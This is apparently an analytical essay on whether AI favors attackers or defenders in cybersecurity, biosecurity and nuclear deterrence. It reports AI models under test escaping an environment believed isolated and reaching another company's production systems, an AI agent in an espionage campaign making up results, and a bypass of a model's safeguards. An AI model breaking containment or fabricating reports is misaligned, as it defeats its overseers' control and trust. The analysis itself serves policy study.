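AI has been less successful in real attacks than in its best test results. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used one of Anthropic's AI agents against about thirty organizations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The human operators had to check the agent's reports because it sometimes made up results.

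Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from such campaigns that AI helps attackers exploit existing gaps but does not yet get them into well-maintained systems. An incident they describe from July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's poor containment. That criticism is fair, but even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed to a flaw that nobody has reported.

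### How many flaws remain

Defenders have had successes too. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the fix came before they could exploit it. In August 2025, the American defense research agency DARPA concluded a two-year competition in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in real open-source software without human help.

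The reasoning behind the zero-day formula implies that such discoveries help the defender a great deal only when few flaws remain. No major software maker seems to have reached that point. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. These programs are among the most thoroughly examined in the world, and their makers have more money and skill than almost any other defender.

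The overlap between independent searches is a better guide to how many flaws remain in a program than the number AI has found, because a large number could mean either that the search is nearly complete or that the program is full of flaws. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 of them are the same. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the teams have found 80, leaving about 20. If 45 of the flaws were the same, the estimated total would be about 67, and only one or two would be left.

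Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method can make software look safer than it is if both teams use similar AI models, because they will find the same flaws and miss the same ones. An attacker with a different model might find many that both teams missed.

The total number of flaws also keeps changing. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that people with little or no programming experience now use AI to create software, and that some of this code is poor and ends up in companies' systems. Lohn is less pessimistic about code in general and thinks that, with modest further progress, AI could examine and repair huge amounts of old code that humans don't have the time or interest to check. The number of flaws could therefore fall in old, stable programs while it rises in new ones.

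### A contest between attackers and defenders

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI attack and defense simultaneously in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing computer security. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had fifteen minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address.

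At first sight, the agents did much better at defense than at attack. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 percent) repaired at least one flaw, while 13 (28.3 percent) broke into the opponent's machine. If the agents had been equally likely to succeed at both tasks, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

But a repair can break the service that the defender is trying to protect. Switching off a website, for example, prevents hacking but also makes the site unusable. The platform checked whether services were still running, and only 11 teams (23.9 percent) repaired a flaw while keeping everything available. Only 7 (15.2 percent) did so and also kept the other team out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

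Balassone and his coauthors present this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favors attackers. The evidence is weak because a difference that is not statistically significant in 46 teams may still be real. Under the strictest definition, 13 attacks and 7 defenses succeeded. By a standard approximation, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 percentage points in favor of defense to about 30 in favor of attack.

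The success rates for attack and defense are also not direct opposites, because a team could repair one flaw and still lose its machine through another, and a defense counted as complete even if the attacker had failed to find anything. Over half of the matches ended in a draw, most often because both teams kept their services running and neither captured a target file. Only 3 of the 11 wins came from capturing a file. The other 8 depended on which team's services had stayed up, so a team's own mistakes in defense were often a bigger danger to it than the attacker was.

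Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models would probably score differently on both tasks. Defenders will still need to keep services running, however, whereas an attacker usually doesn't mind if something breaks.

### Why fixes arrive late

Companies are slow to install updates because an update may force them to restart their machines, and a faulty one can cause a widespread outage. Since installation is usually the slow step, Lohn expects AI to help more by testing updates than by producing them. It could, for example, predict how an update will interact with a hospital's other software. Some fixes also have permanent drawbacks. A software fix for a flaw in a computer chip may slow the computer, and its owner may prefer to keep the flaw.

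Attackers may soon need much less time to exploit a vulnerability. Murphy and Stone cite research in which turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. If an attacker starts when the fix comes out, a company that installs the fix two weeks later is protected about a week before the exploit is ready. If AI reduces the three weeks to one day, the same company is exposed for thirteen days. Murphy and Stone therefore think slow organizations will need to do more than catch up with today's best defenders. Their figures show that most British businesses do not even aim to install fixes within two weeks.

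The shortage of skilled criminals has so far given these businesses some protection. Suppose breaking into a small company takes $10,000 worth of an expert's time and brings in $3,000 on average. A criminal who wants to make money will leave the company alone, however bad its security is. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the company becomes a profitable target even though its defenses have not changed.

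When a company's weak security leads to a data breach, much of the harm falls on its customers. Murphy and Stone observe that firms tend to sharply increase security spending only after a successful attack. They expect that many organizations will continue to improve their security only after suffering substantial damage.

Lohn is more hopeful about small organizations because much of the security work they neglect is routine. The American government's main guide to securing information systems is almost 500 pages long, and few small firms have the staff to follow it. AI could do much of this work for them, and it might help them more than it helps large technology companies, which already employ experts. But small firms would have to adopt it, which might take years. Murphy and Stone report that only 40 percent of British businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, a cheap and simple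 safeguard that asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password.

### Rivalry between governments

Most of the problems described so far could also exist in a unified world, but political fragmentation adds others. According to Lohn, cybercriminals often live in countries that protect them from their foreign victims, and some work under their host government's direction. A common authority could arrest them if it could identify them.

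Governments that keep software flaws secret for their own attacks leave their own hospitals and power grids open to attacks that use the same flaws. Slayton thinks this is a bad trade-off. Attack and defense require similar skills, so a government can stay ready to attack by practicing on its own systems, and still report the flaws it finds.

A government that enters another country's networks only to learn what attacks are coming may still frighten its rivals. Slayton notes that such spying can look the same as preparation for sabotage, because the difference lies in the intruder's intentions. This makes the security dilemma especially hard to resolve, since a government cannot easily show that its intrusion is defensive.

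AI could also weaken the threat of punishment on which the attacker's dilemma depends. Investigators have often identified hackers by human habits, such as the way they write code. Lohn expects fewer of these clues if AI does more of the work, and an attacker could tell an AI to imitate another group's style. But AI may be good at connecting scattered evidence, and stolen money and political motives will still provide clues, so it is unclear whether attackers will become harder to identify overall.

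### Unequal access to defensive AI

A government can also decide which foreigners may defend themselves with the best tools, because almost everyone outside the United States and China rents access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that these two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, and that they produce all fifty of the top-ranked models.

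Giving a powerful model to selected defenders first can be sensible, because it lets them repair flaws before attackers have the same model. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos, which it initially offered only to a small group of vetted organizations, according to keepingpacenews's *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. If those organizations maintain software used worldwide, people in other countries benefit from their repairs. But a foreign ministry with software no one else uses benefits little unless it also gets early access.

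In June 2026, the US government showed that it could also take access away. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received an order on June 12 to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

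The government did not announce the order, but Reuters saw a copy. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Six days after the order, four members of Congress sent him a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had and whether other models with the same abilities were still available. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

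Anthropic believed the order was based on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that defenders use the same ability every day. Even if the government's fears were justified, any control of this kind that keeps a model from foreign attackers also keeps it from foreign defenders, because an AI that can find a flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it.

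The Commerce Department restored access in stages. A June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed approved entities to use Mythos 5 again. DW described them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. For about four days, a few American firms could use a model that even close allies of the United States could not. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the license requirement.

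The interruption lasted less than three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger to other countries is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. They worry about what happens when defense depends more on advanced AI. Attackers can download open-weight models or misuse ordinary accounts, and a ban by nationality is hard to enforce on individual users. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while its enemies kept nearly equivalent ones for attack.

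Most countries cannot solve this by training their own leading models. The cost of training one has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to exceed a billion dollars by 2027. Matching an older model gets cheaper, since better methods halve the computing power required about every eight months, reducing it to an eighth after two years. A determined country can therefore always have a model as good as last year's best. That may be good enough to sort through alarms or check routine code, but it may miss flaws that an attacker finds with this year's model.

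The alternative is to run someone else's open-weight model on domestic computers, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. No foreign government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, but China could stop its companies from releasing future models, and the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep their own copies of the models, along with the computers to run them.

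Dependence on another country's AI has been compared to dependence on GPS. The United States once deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia and China built their own systems, and so did Europe, despite its decades of alliance with Washington. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Similar duplication in AI would be expensive, but it might improve security. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems write and defend most of the world's software, one weakness could expose many targets at once. Models developed independently by different countries would be less likely to share that weakness, though a single developer could also reduce the danger by making its model vary its work.

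## Engineered pathogens and defenses against them

People often call biology offense-dominant, mainly because a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease) multiplies in the people it infects at no cost to the attacker, while somebody has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. In software, by contrast, a company can copy a repair to a million machines at almost no cost.

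In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that pathogens "spread rapidly on their own", whereas defenders have to detect an outbreak and then organize vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they respond extremely quickly, much of the damage will already be done. He therefore expects defenders to keep relying mainly on prevention unless better technology shifts the balance. He is more hopeful about software, where he thinks defenders might keep up if they invest enough.

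RAND (2024) described an "economic imbalance between offense and defense in biotechnology", using an example that starts from the marginal cost to a university laboratory of recreating a dangerous virus. That cost excludes the building, equipment and years of training the university has already paid for. A group starting from nothing would need all of these, so the comparison makes attack look cheaper than it would be for most attackers. The cost of defense is also hard to determine, because vaccine research and clean air protect people from natural diseases too.

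The *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to prepare, gave the claim wider circulation. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that "one study suggests that offence is currently favoured" in biosecurity, and that AI may tilt the balance further. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which Casey Aveggio and three coauthors published at RAND in 2025. Its subtitle is *Identifying and Describing High-Level Asymmetries*, which is a different task from measuring a cost ratio. The safety report cites no other evidence for the statement, so the number of contributors does not make it any stronger than that one study.

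### When an outbreak stops growing

Defenders do not have to protect everyone, because an outbreak shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case infects *R* others when nobody has any protection. If a share *p* of the population then gets full protection, each case infects only *R*(1 − *p*) others. That number falls below one when *p* is greater than

1 − 1/*R*

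If each case infects three others, protecting about 67 percent of people stops the growth. If each case infects ten, it takes 90 percent.

Above this threshold, an attacker can infect a few people and let the pathogen spread to the rest, but below it the attacker has to infect many more people directly. If *R* is three and 70 percent of people have protection, each case infects 0.9 others, so every person the attacker infects leads to ten cases in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). With 90 percent protected, the total is only about 1.4, and the attacker would have to infect about 700,000 people directly to make a million sick.

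The formula holds only if protection always works. If a vaccine prevents infection in only 80 percent of recipients, the share of people who must be vaccinated rises from 67 to 83 percent when *R* is three. When *R* is ten, defenders would need other measures even if everyone were vaccinated.

The herd immunity threshold assumes that people mix evenly, but they mostly meet family, colleagues and other people in their own country. Suppose two countries are of equal size, one with 95 percent of its people protected and the other with 45 percent. The average is 70 percent, which is above the threshold for a disease with an *R* of three. But in the second country each case infects an average of 1.65 others, so the outbreak grows. Travelers then keep bringing the disease into the first country, and each new infection abroad is another chance for the pathogen to mutate in a way that defeats the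 vaccine. A rich country therefore has a stronger self-interest in paying for its neighbors' vaccines than in paying for their border defenses.

### Defenses that work before anyone knows the pathogen

Vaccines and most drugs work only against particular pathogens, so defenders have to identify the pathogen or guess it correctly in advance. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an online summary of research, Covid-19 showed that scientists can design a vaccine within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence. Testing and manufacturing the vaccine took far longer. Chinese scientists published the sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the delay to 100 days.

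Other defenses work against a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

| Defense | Must defenders know the pathogen? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Yes | Testing, manufacture and delivery take months |
| Drugs | Usually, though some antivirals work on many viruses | Patients have to get them in time |
| Air filters and ultraviolet light | No | Somebody has to install them beforehand |
| Masks and other protective equipment | No | People need a supply and have to wear it |
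| Genetic sequencing of samples to spot new outbreaks | No | It gives a warning but does not stop infection |

These general defenses can make the difference between a vaccine that arrives in time and one that doesn't. Suppose each case infects three others a week later. Starting from one case, there would be about 4.8 million new cases in the fourteenth week, when a 100-day vaccine would be ready. If filters and masks cut the number each case infects to 1.5, there would be about 290. The outbreak would still be growing, but a vaccine could end it. If the vaccine took eleven months instead, even the slower outbreak would reach about 190 million new cases a week. (These figures ignore people who are already immune and people who stay home out of fear, both of which would slow the spread.)

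An earlier warning helps in the same way. When cases triple every week, responding two weeks sooner means facing a ninth as many.

The effects of partial measures also multiply. If clean air prevents 40 percent of infections and masks prevent 30 percent of the rest, an *R* of three falls to 1.26. Vaccinating 21 percent of people would then stop the growth in infections, compared with 67 percent without the other measures. The same arithmetic underlies Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, which ends without a lockdown.

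It is less certain how well the general defenses work in practice. EA Crux Project states that far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light, can inactivate over 95 percent of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people. If it also prevented 95 percent of infections, it would stop even a disease with an *R* of ten. But people infect each other at close range and in places without lamps, so the reduction in infections would be smaller. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well measures to make societies more resilient would work against threats involving AI.

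### Many pathogens and few routes

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions under which growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. The application to disease below is not theirs and rests on reasoning rather than data.

For vaccines, each possible pathogen can be treated as a separate route of attack. The first condition, local defense superiority, sometimes holds. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, but four decades of research have not produced an HIV vaccine. Gap exploitation and aggregative success clearly hold, because an attacker can choose a pathogen that has no vaccine and needs only one such pathogen. Defensive saturation probably fails, since nobody can stockpile a vaccine for every pathogen someone might design. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have already used an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch,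 though it infects only bacteria. If vaccines were the only defense, progress in biotechnology on both sides could keep helping attackers, much as software stays insecure if new flaws appear faster than anyone repairs them.

General defenses work by blocking the routes that diseases use to spread. Diseases pass between people through the air, by touch, in water or food, or by way of insects, and a new pathogen has to use one of these few routes. Cities with modern water and sewage systems have nearly closed the water route, which protects them against new strains of cholera as well as old ones. Air is the largest route still open. Defenders could conceivably block enough airborne transmission, because they only have to bring the number of people each case infects below one on average. This would be hardest at home, where families share rooms and meals.

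Defensive saturation is therefore much more plausible with general defenses than with vaccines alone. Reaching the later, defensive stage may depend less on advances in biology than on whether people pay for clean air before they need it. Even then, defenders would have to prepare separately for poisons and for germs that do not spread from person to person, since lowering *R* does nothing against those.

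### Mirror-image bacteria

A mirror-image bacterium, which nobody has yet made, might defeat the immunity people already have. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of its main building blocks. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Proteins in the body bind to parts of a bacterium, and enzymes cut it into pieces that help the immune system learn what to attack. These proteins would fit mirror-image molecules badly, as a left hand fits a right glove. Past infections and vaccines might then give no protection, and the body might also struggle to develop new immunity. Amodei describes a wider fear that no existing enzyme could break down organisms made of such molecules, so they might spread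 unchecked and, in the worst case, destroy all other life.

He quotes a 2024 report by scientists that concluded people could plausibly create mirror bacteria in "the next one to few decades". He acknowledges great uncertainty about whether anyone can make them and what they would do. One reason for doubt is that the same mismatch would keep mirror bacteria from digesting much of the food around them, although some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no left or right form.

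The threshold formula would be little help here because it assumes that people catch a disease from each other. If the bacteria could live in soil or water, people would keep catching them from the environment. Filters would still trap the bacteria, since they catch particles by size, but nobody can filter the outdoors. Preventing anyone from making the bacteria would be far more reliable.

States might also give up very little by agreeing not to make mirror bacteria. Amodei mentions that mirror-image molecules could be useful as medicines that last longer in the body, but chemists can make such molecules without creating a living organism. The bacteria would also be a poor weapon for a government, since it could not confine them to an enemy's territory. This is one of the easier cases for cooperation among independent states, at least while no one can make such an organism.

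### A trial with 153 beginners

An attack with an existing kind of pathogen takes skill, but AI might reduce the skill needed by coaching novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this effect so far. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 used the internet without AI.

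Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together represent the skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent of the others) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the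 chance of success to more than a doubling.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Even so, the results were far less dramatic than one might expect from the models' test scores. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had beaten 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, according to Bengio and colleagues. But beginners, unlike experts, often can't tell when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because careful handwork is easier to show than to describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less confident that AI was helping them,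 while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks within eight weeks. For people like them, access to a laboratory may have been a bigger barrier than knowledge. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, since AI models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve.

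### What developers concluded

The companies' conclusions were more worrying. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's interval for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling. The results may differ because the trial and Anthropic measured different things. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies of this kind had tested planning and finding information, not hands-on work.

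In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution, though none had definitive evidence that its model would enable a beginner to make a weapon. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5, and Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning.

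By January 2026, Amodei thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Outsiders have trouble checking such judgments because companies publish their biological tests in varying detail and withhold some results they consider too sensitive. Companies also have a reason to play down the dangers of their products, and perhaps a reason to advertise how powerful they are.

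Competition makes the safeguards less dependable. Amodei says that the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous answers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. A rival could save this money by removing its filters, and he knows of nothing that requires companies to keep them. Users can also strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which Bengio and colleagues estimated to be less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also cite a survey of 375 specialized biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

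Some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous information and tools instead. A RAND team described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) proposes tiers of access to the biological data that is easiest to misuse, so that legitimate scientists could still use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends delaying wide access to capabilities that favor attackers while strengthening defensive uses of AI. The main benefit of such limits may be to give defenders more time, but they may also slow medical research, and a government can impose them only on people within its reach.

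### Governments and small groups

A government that releases a contagious pathogen risks both retaliation and infecting its own people. The second risk deterred Stateground until its neighbor built walls.

But governments have not always been so cautious. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge program to develop them. Fear of infecting their own people also deters governments less when a weapon, such as anthrax, does not spread between people. Amodei warns that biology may eventually make more selective attacks possible, for example against people of a particular ancestry. Governments would then have less fear for their own populations, and retaliation would become the main restraint.

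Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and AI could make this easier or harder. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) says AI will probably improve detection and crisis response, but also help states and other groups build more sophisticated weapons. Defensive research can also cause alarm, because a laboratory that studies deadly germs to make vaccines may look to a foreign government like one that makes weapons. Jervis described the same difficulty with weapons that serve both attack and defense.

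Small groups and lone attackers have less to lose. Amodei argues that the world has been protected from them so far because the people able to cause a plague mostly have careers and stable lives, while those who want to kill at random usually lack the discipline to learn how. Exceptions include the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Bruce Ivins, an American biodefense researcher who appears to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Neither used a contagious pathogen. Amodei fears that AI will give the necessary skill to people who already have the motive. This would increase both the number of capable groups and their average willingness to attack.

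Amodei thinks the best objection to fears of engineered pathogens is that violent people may not want to use disease as a weapon. It could infect them too, it is hard to aim, and preparing it takes months of patience that most of them don't have. This is a good reason to expect fewer attacks than a count of violent people would suggest, and Amodei would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible. But he calls this reluctance "very flimsy protection" against rare, patient groups that want to kill as many people as possible.

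Because such groups are hard to deter, governments have to stop them from getting materials or limit the spread of what they release. Governments could have companies that make DNA to order screen each request for dangerous sequences. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, and notes that no federal rule in the United States requires suppliers to screen orders. Even if one country required screening, buyers could look for a supplier in another.

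Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but he sees some chance of it against bioterrorism because even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a government can cheat on a treaty when it wants the banned weapon for itself. A government has much less reason to cheat on a rule that keeps such weapons from sects and lone killers, who might use them on its own cities.

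## Drones, nuclear weapons and advanced AI between states

No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack on its cities, so governments depend mainly on the threat of retaliation for protection. Other governments usually fear retaliation, though sects and lone killers may not. There has been no nuclear attack since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, which suggests that a politically fragmented world can survive even when attack is easy.

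In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon explains this with an idea of the strategist Thomas Schelling. An army once had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's people. Nuclear missiles can destroy a country's cities while its army is still undefeated, so even the losing side in a war can do terrible damage to the winner. This protects weak states as well as strong ones. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, and its economy is tiny. It would need a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a great power if it had no nuclear weapons, but its arsenal can probably deter an invasion without an ally's help.

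Nuclear weapons therefore make it easy to destroy a country's cities but very hard to conquer a country that has them, which shows that making one kind of attack easier can deter another.

Fearon thinks war is still possible between states with nuclear weapons. He compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each government bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The risk is greatest when both states care a great deal, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Berlin and Cuba.

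The record since 1949 is also too short to show that the risk of nuclear war is small. If it had been 1 percent every year, the world would have had a 46 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 77 years (0.99^77). At 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it would have been about 10 percent. So nuclear deterrence disproves the claim that offense-dominance quickly destroys a divided world, but the record is consistent with a yearly risk that would be intolerable over several centuries.

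### Why a shield can frighten a rival

Deterrence by retaliation requires a secure second strike, and a missile shield can threaten it even if the shield is too weak to stop a full attack. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other attacks first with all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100, leaving the rival unable to retaliate.

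The rival then has reason to build more missiles. It may also decide to launch on warning, firing when its sensors indicate an attack, before anything has exploded. This makes a false alarm far more dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 partly to avoid such reactions. According to Fearon, the American withdrawal from the treaty appears to have contributed to Russia's development of weapons that missile defenses can't stop, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

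Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could make a shield good enough to end mutual vulnerability. A shield that stopped 90 of 100 surviving warheads would still let ten through. A state that feared its rival would build a better shield could also hide small nuclear weapons inside the rival's territory. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in huge volumes of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

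### Looking for submarines and mobile missiles

An attacker would need less missile defense if it could first find and destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, which strategists call a splendid first strike. Missiles in silos are the easiest to find. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* simulated an American strike on China's missile silos and concluded that China should not currently expect any of them to survive. Submarines and mobile launchers are much harder to find, so a country's ability to retaliate depends largely on them.

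The attacker has to find all the submarines at almost the same moment. If a country has ten at sea and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the enemy has only a 35 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 percent chance for each, there is still nearly a one in ten chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. (This treats the ten chances as independent. A single flaw that exposed every submarine of the same design would make the attacker's task much easier.)

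Some people expect AI to make the oceans "transparent", meaning that submarines would be easy to find. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests this may happen by the 2030s, as AI begins to coordinate searches and predict where submarines will go. Asia Times mentions Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. It also cites the British analysts Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, who note that this would require several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds and other signals that give each target away.

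The most careful recent study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), is more skeptical. Sanchez examined the technologies that feature in this debate, including quantum sensors and detection from space. He found that only the use of AI to process sound from underwater microphones would improve detection, and he expects that improvement to be gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Submarines may even be getting harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range at which they can be detected by sound in most of the areas it studied.

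Because of geography, a new sensor could endanger one country's deterrent long before another's. Stefanick (2025) observes that American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, so searching for them would be enormously expensive and might well fail. Chinese submarines must pass between islands, several of which belong to American allies, to reach the open Pacific.

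Mobile missiles have less room to hide, but they can move quickly. A truck that drives at 60 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometers half an hour after a satellite last saw it. If the attacking missile arrives ten minutes after the sighting, the area is only a ninth as large. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* warns that satellites can now follow launchers over wide areas by combining ordinary images with radar, which works through clouds and at night. Defenders can still hide launchers through measures such as decoys, tunnels, camouflage and attacks on satellites, according to a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview in which the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence.

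Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work correctly on the first attempt, and even a very capable AI would have no real data for estimating the chance of success. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

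### A first strike that money could buy

The strongest opposing argument, made by Pimpale (2026) in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is that disarming a rival has been physically possible but too expensive, and that a country with a large lead in AI could afford it by the mid-2030s. That country could use large numbers of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, follow them with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could use smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken moral objections to attacking.

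In one of his examples, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If each interceptor stops one missile, the ratio of missile cost to interceptor cost is one tenth, and building a shield against a determined rival is hopeless. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the ratio rises to ten. Missile defense is then cheap, which endangers the rival's deterrent.

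It is doubtful that AI could cut costs this much. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31 and 51 percent of their money on manufacturing and launches and the rest on research, development and administration. Even if AI did the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. For a tenfold reduction, manufacturing and launches would also have to become 68 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there too, since these costs include engineers' salaries and components that are expensive mainly because few are made. But the rival could also use last year's AI to make cheap decoys, so its costs would probably fall too.

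Sanchez considers the detection technologies in the current debate, while Pimpale asks what a country could build if engineering became very cheap. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve new missile submarines would be outdated before its first deployment. They present this as a thought experiment, not a forecast. In such a scenario, Sanchez could be right about every technology he examined and still be wrong about the 2040s.

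Fear of a disarming strike could cause harm even if the strike never becomes possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers that think their weapons have become easier to find will move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Karl Mueller similarly argues in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, as it did in 1914.

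### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence on whether cheap drones favor attack, and the answer depends on whether "attack" means taking land or hitting targets.

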